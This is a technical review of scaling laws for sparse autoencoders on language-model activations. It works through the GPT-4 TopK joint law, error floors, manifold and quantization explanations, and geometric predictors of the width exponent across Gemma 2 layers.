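| α | β_k | β_n | γ | ζ | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.26 | −0.017 | −0.042 | −1.32 | −0.085 |

The June 2024 preprint and the version that appeared at ICLR in 2025 give the same six values. (This α has nothing to do with the weight of the AuxK loss.)

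Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, group the coefficients in a way that is easier to read. For a given k, the law has the form

L = A(k) n^(−b(k)) + F(k).

Substituting the published values gives

A(k) = 0.607 k^0.26

b(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 log k

F(k) = 0.267 k^(−0.085).

The reducible part of the error, A(k) n^(−b(k)), shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, at a rate set by the width exponent b(k). The floor, F(k), remains at any width, possibly because some of the activation has little structure for a dictionary to learn.

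The coefficient β_n is small, so most of the width exponent comes from γ, which links width and k. Because γ is negative, the exponent rises by 0.029 with each doubling of k, from 0.163 at k = 32 to 0.221 at k = 128. Extra latents are thus more useful when the SAE can use more of them at once. On text embeddings, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports exponents between 0.12 and 0.18 that also increase with k.

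The exponent on k also depends on the dictionary width. The reducible part falls as k^(−0.235) at a width of 131,072 and as k^(−0.322) at 1,048,576. The simpler formula A n^(−b) k^(−a) lacks this dependence because both its exponents are constants.

For any width above about 490, the error goes down as k increases, even though β_k is positive. A positive β_k makes A(k), the height of the curve at n = 1, larger for larger k, but the error also falls more steeply with n when k is larger. Above that width, the steeper fall outweighs the higher starting point.

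The last coefficient, η, makes the floor fall with k, but slowly. Quadrupling k lowers the floor by about 11%.

### Worked values

Two values of k and two widths show how the parts add up:

| k | Width n | Reducible part | Floor | Normalised MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 32 | 1,048,576 | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
| 128 | 131,072 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |
| 128 | 1,048,576 | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.277 |

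For the first row, log k is 3.466 and log n is 11.784. The exponent of the reducible part is −0.50 + 0.901 − 0.200 − 1.715 = −1.514, so the reducible part is exp(−1.514) = 0.220. The exponent of the floor is −1.32 − 0.295 = −1.615, so the floor is exp(−1.615) = 0.199.

The width exponents describe only the reducible part, so they overstate how fast the total error falls. Between the two widths in the table, the reducible part at k = 32 falls by 29%, but the total falls by 15%. A plain power law fitted to the two totals would have an exponent of about 0.08, half of 0.163. Comparing width exponents between papers therefore requires checking whether each fit included a floor.

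Starting from an SAE with 131,072 latents and k = 32, quadrupling k lowers the error more than widening the dictionary eightfold. An SAE with 131,072 latents and k = 128 has an error of 0.336, compared with 0.356 for one with 1,048,576 latents and k = 32. According to the formula, an SAE with k = 32 would need about 2.4 million latents to match 0.336. However, k = 128 gives a researcher four times as many active latents to interpret on each token, so it isn't necessarily the better choice.

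Halving the reducible part by increasing width alone takes about 71 times as many latents at k = 32 and 23 times as many at k = 128. If the number of tokens to convergence grows as n^0.65 at both values of k, compute rises by a factor of about 1,100 at k = 32 and 180 at k = 128.

The third decimal place in the table comes from the formula and is little indication of accuracy, since rounding in the published coefficients alone could shift each total by about 0.01. The differences between rows are more reliable, because a change in a coefficient usually moves all the rows in the same direction.

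### ReLU SAEs and larger language models

Gao and colleagues also found that, at an L0 of 128, the error fell faster with width for TopK than for the ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. They estimated the ReLU errors using the interpolation mentioned earlier, which draws a straight line on logarithmic axes between SAEs with higher and lower L0.

The interpolation probably didn't cause the whole difference. If the true curve bends upwards between two measured SAEs, a straight line overestimates the ReLU error slightly, but this would affect the slope only if the overestimate grew with width. That could happen if the measured SAEs were further from 128 at large widths, but Gao and colleagues don't report the distances.

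A flatter line for ReLU SAEs could also come from a higher error floor rather than a smaller width exponent. Suppose shrinkage adds 0.05 to the error at every width. At k = 128, the two totals in the table would become 0.386 and 0.327, and the slope between them would drop from 0.092 to 0.079, even though the reducible error is unchanged. Distinguishing the two explanations would require fitting the full formula to ReLU SAEs at a fixed L0, but Gao and colleagues published only the joint fit for TopK.

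The measured relation between error and width depends on the training method. If it depended only on the activations, TopK and ReLU SAEs would have the same constants. The six coefficients therefore describe TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations, not GPT-4 by itself. This doesn't rule out a common law for all good methods, since the L1 penalty is known to distort the latent values.

The constants also depend on the language model. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with k = 32 on a series of models that share GPT-4's design, the smallest of which used about a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and their width exponents were smaller, so extra latents helped less. Gao and colleagues report an exponent of about 0.26 for GPT-2 Small, compared with the joint law's 0.163 for GPT-4 at k = 32, although the two fits may treat the floor differently.

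Part of the worsening may come from holding k at 32. If activations in larger models contain more features per token, 32 latents are a tighter limit for GPT-4 than for a small model. The joint law also gives lower exponents at lower k. An experiment that raised k along with model size could show how much of the effect remains.

### Limits of the fit

Gao and colleagues studied one layer in each language model. It was five-sixths of the way through the network in the GPT-4 series and layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 Small. They chose late layers, hoping to find many features not yet specialised for predicting the next token. Their tests on GPT-2 Small showed that the error at a given n and k differs between layers, so at least some of the law's constants must vary by layer. Zaher and colleagues later fitted the law layer by layer in other models.

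All the experiments also used short passages of 64 tokens. Later tokens are harder to reconstruct, so the same n and k would probably give a higher average error on longer passages.

Six parameters are a lot to fit to a surface that looks this smooth, and how well the data determine them depends on the number of widths at each k. With only two widths, curves with and without a floor can both pass through the two errors, so Zaher and colleagues fitted a floor only at layers with SAEs of at least three widths. Gao and colleagues had more widths than that, but they don't report uncertainties for the coefficients or how closely the formula matches each SAE.

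Gao and colleagues restrict the law to values of k that are small compared with d, the dimension of the activation vector. Once k reaches d, an SAE could in principle reconstruct any vector exactly, so the error should reach zero. The fitted floor, however, is still about 0.12 at k = 10,000. The plot of the joint law for GPT-4 includes k = 512, which may still be small for that model, but the paper doesn't give GPT-4's d.

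The range of widths is also limited. The width axis of the joint law's plot has marks at 10,000 and 100,000 latents, so the table's two values for 1,048,576 latents are probably extrapolations.

Gao and colleagues left the much wider 16-million-latent SAE out of the consistent L(N) series because its training stopped after 40 billion tokens, before it converged. They plot its best checkpoint next to the series in an appendix, but its error reflects both its width and the early stop.

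### Is the law a prediction?

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the paper, describes "smooth and predictable scaling". The smoothness is well supported, but the paper does not show predictability in the stricter sense that a law fitted to some SAEs also holds for others.

Gao and colleagues used the measured errors both to choose the form of the scaling law and to set its six coefficients. At first they saw no reason to include a floor on the error, because an arbitrarily large SAE can reconstruct its inputs perfectly. They added one because the fit was substantially worse without it. By Worrall's standard, the data that led them to add the floor can't also count as confirming a prediction of it.

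A good fit is still some evidence for the form of the joint law. The plot covers five values of k, and fitting a separate curve to each, with its own height, exponent and floor, would take 15 adjustable constants. The joint law uses six. Six are enough only because the height, exponent and floor all change with k in a simple way, which the mathematics of TopK does not guarantee.

A test outside the fitted range would be stronger, but it has to go far enough to distinguish the law from a straight line on logarithmic axes, which has no floor. For k = 32, a line through the law's values at widths of 16,384 and 131,072 gives 0.346 at 1,048,576 latents, while the law gives 0.356. That difference is no larger than the effect of rounding the coefficients. At 16.8 million latents, the line gives 0.268 and the law gives 0.299, which should be easy to tell apart.

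The 16-million-latent SAE was wide enough for such a test, but only a converged SAE could have passed it. If an unconverged SAE has a higher error than the law predicts, insufficient training can explain the difference. A lower error at the same k would have been evidence against the law, because further training should only have widened the gap.

The two published floors are also hard to reconcile. The formula for L(C) approaches 0.09 as compute grows, while the joint law's floor is 0.177 at k = 128 and would reach 0.09 only at a k of roughly 360,000. For a fixed k, an SAE trained on a limited budget can't have a lower error than the best converged SAEs of any width. Yet the L(C) curve passes below the floor for k = 128 at about 0.5% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and below 0.157, the floor for k = 512, at about 11%. The plot of the joint law includes no k above 512, so if the SAEs behind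 L(C) had a k within the plotted range, at least one of the formulas must fail by the time compute passes 11%. Both floors lie well below most of the errors used to fit them, so neither is a measurement of the error of an enormous SAE.

OpenAI suggested that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of latents. At k = 32, the joint law gives an error of about 0.25 for a billion latents and 0.22 for a trillion. If the law held at that scale, even a trillion latents would miss more than a fifth of the variance unless k also increased. But a dictionary with a trillion latents is millions of times wider than the SAEs in the fit, and the assumption that the number of training tokens can grow more slowly than the number of latents would probably fail long before that width.

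## Why the error follows a power law and where the floor comes from

The floor makes up nearly all of the error that the joint law predicts at a trillion latents. Even at a million latents and k = 32, it accounts for 0.199 of a total of 0.356, or about 56%. The law therefore predicts that most of what large dictionaries fail to reconstruct will be whatever the floor represents.

### How the floor entered the law

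Scaling laws for language models often include a constant too, which is understood as the prediction loss that even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. An SAE receives the same vector it has to reproduce, so Gao and colleagues had no such reason to include a constant and added it only to improve the fit.

With unlimited width, an SAE can reconstruct any activation x perfectly, even at k = 1. The OpenAI code starts training with random directions and scales the encoder so that reconstructions are about as long as the inputs. In an infinitely wide dictionary, the 32 random directions with the highest scores would all lie along x, so their scaled sum would equal x before any training.

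The floor therefore can't be the error of an infinitely wide dictionary. At best, it approximates an error curve that is nearly flat over the widths anyone can train and falls again at much larger widths.

Lakatos distinguished three ways a change to a theory can be ad hoc: it makes no new predictions (ad hoc₁), its new predictions aren't borne out (ad hoc₂), or it doesn't follow from the theory's central idea (ad hoc₃). Adding the floor was not ad hoc₁, because laws with and without a floor predict clearly different errors far beyond the fitted widths. Gao and colleagues had no converged SAE wide enough to test which is right, so their data can't show whether the floor was ad hoc₂. It does look ad hoc₃, because nothing in the idea that activations are sums of a few directions implies a constant floor.

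### Noise as a slow component

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" hypothesizes that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that extra latents help less with the less structured ones. Pure noise is the extreme case. For TopK SAEs with k = 32 trained on random Gaussian vectors of the same dimension as GPT-2 Small's activations (768), the error fell roughly as n^(−0.04), where n is the number of latents, compared with n^(−0.26) on GPT-2 Small.

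When the width grows 64-fold, an error that follows n^(−0.26) falls by 66%, while one that follows n^(−0.04) falls by only 15%. A fit over that range could therefore include most of the slower component in a constant floor, even though that component would shrink by almost half between 131,072 latents and a trillion.

The experiment confirms that noise would produce a slow component, but not that activations contain noise. The comparison with GPT-2 Small is also uneven, because the description suggests that the random vectors varied equally in every direction, while activations vary much more in some directions than in others. This difference alone should make the error fall faster for activations, because the dictionary has fewer important directions to cover. Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the activations would be a better control. Without it, the gap between 0.04 and 0.26 shows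 only that activations differ from noise that varies equally in every direction, not that they are sums of sparse features.

### What the unexplained error contains

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied the residual e = x − x̂ of published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted the matrix M that best predicts e from x, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on another 97,000. This splits the residual into a linear error, Mx, and a nonlinear error, e − Mx.

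If an SAE's only error were to ignore some directions, its residual would be the part of x along them. That is a linear function of x, so M would predict it perfectly. M explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the residual, depending on the SAE. M did more than undo shrinkage, because a correction for shrinkage would point along x, and the cosine between the predicted error and x was only about 0.5.

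The linear error shrank as dictionaries grew wider. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a given L0. In other layers it seemed to fall somewhat, although there were fewer SAEs to compare. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60 and widths from about 16,000 to a million, the unexplained fraction of the variance followed

0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317),

and the nonlinear error was about 0.122.

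Here a floor also appeared on another company's model, with JumpReLU SAEs instead of TopK, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of the OpenAI fit. About two-thirds of this floor is nonlinear error, if that error really stays constant. The rest is linear error that, according to the fitted curve, never goes away.

If noise had its own directions and the SAE left it out, it would appear as linear error, so noise of this kind could account for at most about a third of the Gemma floor. Noise in the same directions as the features is harder to rule out, because M can't cleanly separate the two.

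Engels and colleagues also asked whether the nonlinear error consists of features that the SAE hasn't learned yet. They trained one new SAE on each kind of error from a 16,000-latent SAE. The new SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear error and 54% for the linear error. In automated tests, latents from the nonlinear error were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction, but they are too small to show that the two errors are entirely different in kind. Both kinds of error also raised the language model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size, so leaving out the nonlinear error makes the model's predictions worse.

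Another experiment kept each decoder and the number of active latents but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that chooses latents step by step. The fitted curve became

0.136 + 2.342 n^(−0.272).

The floor fell by more than a quarter, although the activations and dictionaries were the same. The two formulas differ by only 0.03 at a million latents, while their floors differ by 0.05. The floor depends partly on the encoder and partly on how the fit extends the curve. The nonlinear error barely changed, from 0.122 to 0.117, so it is a more stable quantity to explain.

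The nonlinear error did fall as L0 rose, which suggests another source for the floor. If an activation contains 100 features and k is 32, the SAE has to leave some out, however many latents it has, unless it learns latents for combinations of features. There are so many combinations that extra width would help only slowly. This would explain why the joint law's floor falls with k. However, raising k from 32 to 128 lowers the floor by only 11%. If omitted features were the main source, each of the 96 extra latents would have to recover very little.

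### Dividing latents among features

To explain the error above the floor, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the SAE as having a fixed number of latents to divide among features. They adapted this model from one Ari Brill proposed in 2024 for neural networks in general.

Suppose that feature i is present on a fraction p_i of inputs, that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, and that each latent serves only one feature. The losses from different features then add up. If feature i receives m_i latents and its loss is L_i(m_i) when it is present, the total is

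Σ p_i L_i(m_i), with Σ m_i = n.

The best SAE chooses the m_i that make this total smallest.

In the simplest case, every feature is either on or off, so one latent is enough for each. The best SAE gives its n latents to the n most common features. Apart from the sparsity penalty, the remaining loss is the combined frequency of all the features it has missed. Let the features be in order of frequency, with

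p_i ∝ i^(−(1+α)).

Summing over all i above n gives a loss proportional to n^(−α). With α = 0.5, quadrupling the number of latents halves the loss. On this account, the width exponent measures how quickly features become rare. This agrees with Templeton and colleagues' finding that SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet acquired latents for concepts roughly in order of how often the concepts appeared.

The other case is a feature manifold, a feature whose values lie on a curve or surface instead of along a single direction. Researchers have found circular ones in language models. When Michaud and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew into the dozens, with each latent active on a shorter arc. The circle is still a single feature, so the extra latents make the reconstruction sparser or more accurate without finding new features.

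Suppose now that the loss on every feature falls as m^(−β). At the best allocation, moving one latent from one feature to another brings no gain, so p_i m_i^(−(1+β)) is the same for all features that have latents. This gives

m_i ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)).

If β is larger than α, the exponent in this formula is between 0 and −1. The sum of the m_i then keeps growing as the SAE includes rarer features, so common features take a shrinking share of the latents. The number of features found grows in proportion to n, and the loss falls as n^(−α), as it does when features are either on or off.

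If β is smaller than α, the sum converges, and the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes. The number of features found then grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the loss falls as n^(−β). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, making the dictionary ten times as wide yields only about 5.4 times as many features.

One manifold is enough to cause this. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and all the others on-or-off features. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents had gone to the manifold. Under the allocation rule, a β of about 0.05 would produce these numbers.

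The error follows a power law whether β is larger or smaller than α, so the error alone does not show whether extra latents represent new features or subdivide old ones. Telling these cases apart requires separate estimates of α and β, and neither estimate is reliable yet.

To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues measured how often latents activate in two Gemma Scope SAEs. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most common latent, frequency fell approximately as rank to the power −0.74 in one SAE and −0.57 in the other. They take this to suggest an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But if frequency falls as i^(−(1+α)), an exponent of −0.74 makes α about −0.26, and α must be positive in the model. The mismatch may arise because frequencies fall faster beyond the 10,000th latent, or because latents don't match features one to one. As a highly speculative alternative, they also suggest borrowing the exponents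 of language models' own scaling laws, which range from 0.07 to 0.34.

β depends on the shape of the manifold. On the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss fell with an exponent of only about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. When the points varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if features varied in strength, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The SAE had learned one latent for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against a large build-up of latents on manifolds, because real features probably vary in strength.

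They also looked for the build-up directly by checking whether latents had decoder columns that point in nearly the same direction, as they should when they cover one small manifold. Few did in the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine above 0.97, but in the one they examined, all of those neighbours were dead. An SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had many more close pairs, but these may be plain duplicates, which its L1 penalty does little to discourage.

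### Covering a cloud of points

The simplest rival explanation doesn't depend on features. With k = 1, an SAE resembles vector quantization, which stores n points and replaces each vector with the nearest one, as in k-means. As n grows, the distances between vectors and their nearest points shrink at a rate mathematicians have known for decades.

In one dimension, n evenly spaced points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of length 1/n, and the mean squared error is 1/(12n²). In d dimensions, the region closest to each point has a volume proportional to 1/n, so its width is proportional to n^(−1/d) and the squared error to n^(−2/d).

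*Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences* (Boutoille and Pagès, 2026) gives the modern form of Zador's theorem, which makes this precise. If the data have a density and don't take extreme values too often, n^(2/d) times the lowest possible squared error approaches a positive constant as n grows. The shape of the density affects the constant but not the exponent. Zador studied the problem in his 1960s doctoral thesis, and Graf and Luschgy gave the first complete proof for general distributions in 2000.

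An SAE with k = 1 has a slight advantage over k-means because its latent values can match the length of each vector, so it only has to cover directions, which have d − 1 dimensions. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the squared error would still approach zero only as n^(−2/767), so halving it would take about 10^115 times as many latents.

Data that lie on a thin surface or a fractal set have no density in the full space, and their squared error falls faster than the theorem's usual rate of n^(-2/d). *Quadratic optimal functional quantization of stochastic processes and numerical applications* (2007) notes that mathematicians have defined a "quantization dimension" for such cases, which can be much smaller than d. Activations lying near a low-dimensional set could therefore be enough to produce a power law with a sizeable exponent.

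The extension to larger k is less exact. Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, considered signals of d dimensions with no structure and asked how well the best k columns from a dictionary of n could reproduce them. They showed that a good dictionary brings the squared error down to about

n^(−2k/d).

The method approximates the signal with one column, then approximates what is left with another, and so on. Each step multiplies the error by about n^(−2/d), so even pure noise has an accurate sparse description if the dictionary is large enough. No dictionary can do substantially better, according to a bound that Jeong and Kim credit to *Denoising by Sparse Approximation* (Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues, 2006).

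This result applies in the limit of high dimension, with dictionaries that grow exponentially with d. A dictionary of 131,072 latents has size 2^17, and the exponent 17 is small compared with d = 768. The result also assumes a careful search for columns, while an SAE scores all of its latents in one pass. For k = 32 and d = 768, the formula gives a width exponent of 64/768, or about 0.083. Gao and colleagues measured half that exponent on noise.

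The one-pass encoder may explain the difference. Take random unit vectors as an untrained dictionary for this noise. The 32 highest scores among 131,072 directions correspond to an average cosine of t ≈ 0.135 with the input. If the encoder adds up these directions and scales the sum as well as possible, the relative error is approximately

(1 − t²) / (1 − t² + kt²),

or about 0.63. With eight times as many directions, it is about 0.57. The width exponent over this range is therefore about 0.05, close to the measured 0.04. Little more than the geometry of 768 dimensions seems necessary to explain the result on noise.

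The exponent for GPT-2 Small, 0.26, is about three times what the formula gives for 768 dimensions, so the model's activations are easier to cover than unstructured noise in 768 dimensions. But unstructured noise in about 246 dimensions (64/0.26) would also give an exponent of 0.26.

The effect of k is a harder test. Jeong and Kim's formula makes the width exponent proportional to k, so going from k = 32 to k = 128 should quadruple it. In the rough calculation with random directions, it doubles. In the joint law for GPT-4, it rises by only 36%, from 0.163 to 0.221. The explanation based on covering a cloud of fixed dimension therefore predicts the right direction of change but too large an effect. The cloud's effective dimension could vary with the level of detail, but unless that dimension were measured independently, the explanation would be as adjustable as the curve it is meant to explain.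 The allocation model doesn't predict the effect of k either, because it sets no limit on how many latents are active.

### Neighbouring latents as a test

A clean power law is thus compatible with three possibilities. The latents could represent separate features whose frequencies fall off as a power law, small patches of a few common manifolds, or patches of a cloud with no features at all. These possibilities differ in where the new latents go when the dictionary gets wider.

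| Picture | What extra latents do | Nearest neighbours as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | Detect rarer features | Little closer |
| Common manifolds | Divide manifolds more finely | Much closer for a growing group of latents |
| Featureless cloud | Cover the whole cloud more finely | Closer for nearly all latents |

The most useful measurement would be the angle between each live latent's decoder column and its nearest live neighbour, in a series of converged SAEs with the same k and increasing width. For a featureless cloud at k = 1, the squared angle should shrink with width at about the same rate as the error. Fitting the error curve does not reveal these angles. The Gemma Scope result is a first step and is evidence against extensive tiling in that layer, but a trend with width would be more informative than the distribution at a few widths.

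Latents with similar directions could still represent separate features. For example, a latent for dogs may split into similar latents for different breeds as the dictionary grows. The inputs that activate the latents can help distinguish this case from a manifold. Neighbouring latents along a manifold should respond to overlapping or adjoining ranges of a continuous variable, such as a date or an angle. Retraining the SAE from a different random start should move the boundaries between these ranges, but not the boundaries between separate features.

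## Whether the law holds for other layers, models and dictionary types

The six constants of the joint law describe TopK SAEs at one layer of GPT-4. Other researchers have since fitted similar formulas to other layers, models and kinds of dictionary. Most fitted new constants to their own data, which tests the law less strictly than predicting results with constants fixed in advance.

### One formula at 68 layers

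Zaher and colleagues carried out the largest of these studies on Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. They used 312 SAEs from the 26 layers of the 2-billion-parameter model (2B) and 532 from the 42 layers of the 9-billion-parameter model (9B). All 844 are JumpReLU SAEs, which have no fixed k. Google trained several SAEs at each layer and width with different sparsity settings, which gave them different L0s.

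Zaher and colleagues measured the L0 and error of every SAE on web text and used the measured L0 in place of k. They interpolated between SAEs to compare widths at the same L0. When they left out one SAE and estimated its error from the others at the same layer and width, the estimate was usually almost exact.

Their error measure differs slightly from normalised MSE. They divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation vector rather than by the error of predicting the mean, and they discard the tokens with the most extreme values. These choices change the level of the error from layer to layer but should have little effect on how steeply it falls with width on logarithmic axes.

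The analysis has two stages. In the first, they fitted this formula at each layer:

log L = a₀ + β_n log n + β_k log k + γ log n log k

This is the joint law without its floor, which is omitted because at most layers the SAEs have only two widths: about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on 2B, and about 16,000 and 131,000 on 9B. For a given k, the width exponent is −(β_n + γ log k).

Having only two widths at 62 of the 68 layers also weakens the test of the formula. At a fixed width, the formula is a straight line in log k. Two widths give two lines, and their slopes and intercepts determine all four of the formula's constants. At these layers, the fit therefore tests whether the error is a power of k, but not whether it is a power of n, since a straight line passes through any two points. The other six layers, three in each model, have up to seven widths.

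In the second stage, Zaher and colleagues tried to predict each layer's exponent from the shape of its activations. They measured the shape without an SAE, and on different documents from those they used to measure the errors.

### Intrinsic dimension and curvature

The activation vectors at one layer form a cloud of points in a space of 2,304 dimensions for the 2B model and 3,584 for the 9B model. The cloud's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying inside it. The Earth's surface, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although it lies in three-dimensional space.

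Zaher and colleagues estimated this number from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the number within a distance r grows as r^d, and the chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest is 2^(−d). This chance is one in four on a surface (d = 2) and about one in a million for d = 20, so nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension. At the six layers with more than two widths, the estimates were roughly between 15 and 26.

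Curvature describes how quickly the cloud bends away from a flat approximation. For example, if a line touches a circle of radius 1 at one point, a point 0.2 radians further along the circle is about 0.02 from the line, and a point 0.1 radians along is about 0.005 from it. Halving the distance along the circle divides the gap by about four.

To estimate curvature, Zaher and colleagues fitted one flat space to each point's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, both with the estimated intrinsic dimension. They then compared the share of variance that lay outside each flat space. The two shares should be about equal if the cloud is flat, and the share for the 200 neighbours should be larger if it is curved.

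This estimate may also respond to noise, which is one of the proposed explanations of the floor. Thirty neighbours span at most 30 directions, so the best 20 directions must capture at least two-thirds of their variance. With 200 neighbours, the best 20 are only guaranteed to capture a tenth. A flat cloud of points with a little noise in hundreds of directions could therefore look curved.

### Predicting the exponent

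At k = 50, the exponent is high in the first layers, falls to a low point in the middle of the network, and rises to a peak about five-sixths of the way through. Reconstruction error is highest in the middle layers, where the intrinsic dimension peaks.

Curvature was the best single predictor of the exponent. Zaher and colleagues report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. When they predicted each 9B layer's exponent from the other 41 layers, curvature alone gave an R² of 0.869 and intrinsic dimension alone gave 0.738. On 2B, the figures were 0.976 and 0.816.

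Neighbouring layers have very similar exponents, so predicting the exponent of a single missing layer is fairly easy. In a stricter test, Zaher and colleagues left out about a quarter of the layers at a time, together with the layer on either side of the gap. Curvature alone gave an R² of 0.59 on 2B and 0.78 on 9B, and curvature with intrinsic dimension gave 0.83 and 0.96. The best formula that used only the layer's position in the network gave −0.29 and 0.18, where a negative value means worse than predicting the average.

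The comparison somewhat favours geometry, because the geometric formula uses a new measurement at every missing layer, while the positional formula uses only the layer's number and has to extrapolate a curve. A fairer test would compare geometry with another property of the activations, such as how quickly the variance falls from one principal component to the next. After Zaher and colleagues removed a flexible curve in depth, less than 2% of the variation in the exponent remained, and geometry could not predict it. The Gemma results therefore connect the exponent to the shape of the activations, but they can't separate curvature from other properties that change smoothly with depth.

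Zaher and colleagues also fitted the relation between geometry and exponent on 2B, froze its constants, and used it to predict the exponents of 9B's 42 layers from that model's geometry. With curvature alone, the predictions had an R² of 0.920, compared with 0.929 for the best straight line fitted directly to the 9B exponents. Predicting 2B's exponents from the 9B fit gave an R² of 0.970, compared with 0.979 for the best direct fit.

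The 9B exponents were not used to set the constants, so by Worrall's standard this success counts as support. The support is limited because the two models belong to one family and the same team trained all the SAEs. The forecast was also only about slopes between two widths, and nobody used it to predict an SAE's error at an untried width.

### The near match with GPT-4

The Gemma exponents come within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value at the same relative depth. The joint law gives 0.181 for GPT-4 at k = 50, and the Gemma peak near five-sixths depth is a little lower. These exponents are not directly comparable, because the GPT-4 exponent describes only the reducible part of the error, while the Gemma exponents come from a fit with no term for irreducible error. The two sets of results also come from different companies' models and different kinds of SAE.

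At k = 50, the joint law gives GPT-4 errors of 0.480 at 16,384 latents and 0.390 at 131,072. A plain power law through these two values has an exponent of about 0.10, well below the Gemma peak of roughly 0.15.

At the six layers with enough widths, Zaher and colleagues also fitted the full law with a floor. This allows a closer comparison:

| Model and layers | Exponent without a floor | Exponent with a floor |
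|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, five-sixths depth | 0.10 | 0.181 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 5, 12 and 19 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 0.38 to 0.40 |

When both fits include a floor, the exponents for 2B are about twice GPT-4's, so the form of the law carries over better than its constants. Gao and colleagues also found higher exponents in smaller models within the GPT-4 family, but the size of the difference here makes the near match look mostly coincidental.

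Training budgets add to the uncertainty. Google trained the SAEs on 4 billion tokens at widths up to about 16,000, on 8 billion at widths from about 32,000 to 524,000, and on 16 billion at about a million. If the number of tokens to convergence grows as n^0.65 and 4 billion is enough at a width of 16,000, an SAE with 131,000 latents would need about 15 billion tokens and one with a million about 60 billion. The wider SAEs probably stopped before converging, so the error would fall more slowly with width than it should, and the fitted floors would be too high.

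### Floors at six layers

Within each model, layers with higher curvature and higher intrinsic dimension had higher floors. With three layers per model, random orderings would match this well in both models about one time in 36. Zaher and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

The 2B layers also show why curvature predicts the exponent so well. As curvature rose, the exponent fitted without a floor fell from 0.23 to 0.12, while the exponent fitted with a floor hardly changed. In these layers, curvature seems to be related mainly to the floor, and a higher floor flattens the curve, which lowers the exponent when the fit leaves the floor out.

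Before fitting the floors, Zaher and colleagues discarded 19 of 212 measurements because the error rose with width or followed an implausible pattern. They argue that no version of the law allows such measurements, but that makes them counterexamples unless something else explains them. Undertraining is a plausible explanation, since most of the discarded measurements came from the two largest widths. Those widths also provide the most information about a floor, so the fits are weakest where the law most needs testing. At the first two layers of 9B, even the SAE with 131,000 latents had a higher error at k = 50 than the one with 16,000.

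They also compared the floor with three alternatives, including a sum of two power laws, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The floor scored best at five of the six layers. This does not show that the error stops falling, since a constant will also score better than a second power law that declines very slowly.

### Artificial clouds of known shape

Dimension and curvature rise and fall together in Gemma, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial clouds to vary each one separately. Each cloud lies in 128-dimensional space and starts as a flat piece of d-dimensional space, with d between 4 and 16. In all but 13 clouds, smooth waves then bend this flat piece into the remaining dimensions, and the height of the waves sets the curvature.

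For each cloud, they trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 at five widths from 256 to 4,096. They used the same stopping rule at every width, which removes the problem of unequal training budgets.

The main analysis covers only the 113 curved clouds with d of at least 7. Near any point, a curved cloud extends in d directions and can bend into up to d(d + 1)/2 others. For d = 6 the total is at most 27 directions, which 32 active latents can cover. For d = 7 it can reach 35, so the limit on active latents begins to matter.

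| Predictor | Variation explained in the rate of improvement with width | Variation explained in the error at 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension alone | 82% | 23% |
| Curvature alone | 9% | 51% |
| Both | 90% | 76% |

Intrinsic dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell, while curvature had more influence on how much error remained at the largest width. SAEs reconstructed the flat clouds almost perfectly, with errors below 0.00002. This agrees with the 2B layers, where curvature correlated with the error floor. The results also resemble the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, in which the shape of a feature's manifold determines how quickly extra latents reduce its error. However, Zaher and colleagues consider the whole cloud of activations rather than single features.

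The experiment shows that each property can have these effects, but not that these properties cause the differences between Gemma's layers. The curvature of the artificial clouds was known from their construction, so the experiment doesn't test whether the estimate used on Gemma separates curvature from noise.

An unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly, even at k = 1. Zaher and colleagues are therefore wrong when they sometimes say that no number of latents could remove the remaining error, on the grounds that k directions span only a flat space. In their conclusion, they more carefully say that the error falls only slowly over the widths people can train.

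### What the Gemma results imply for k

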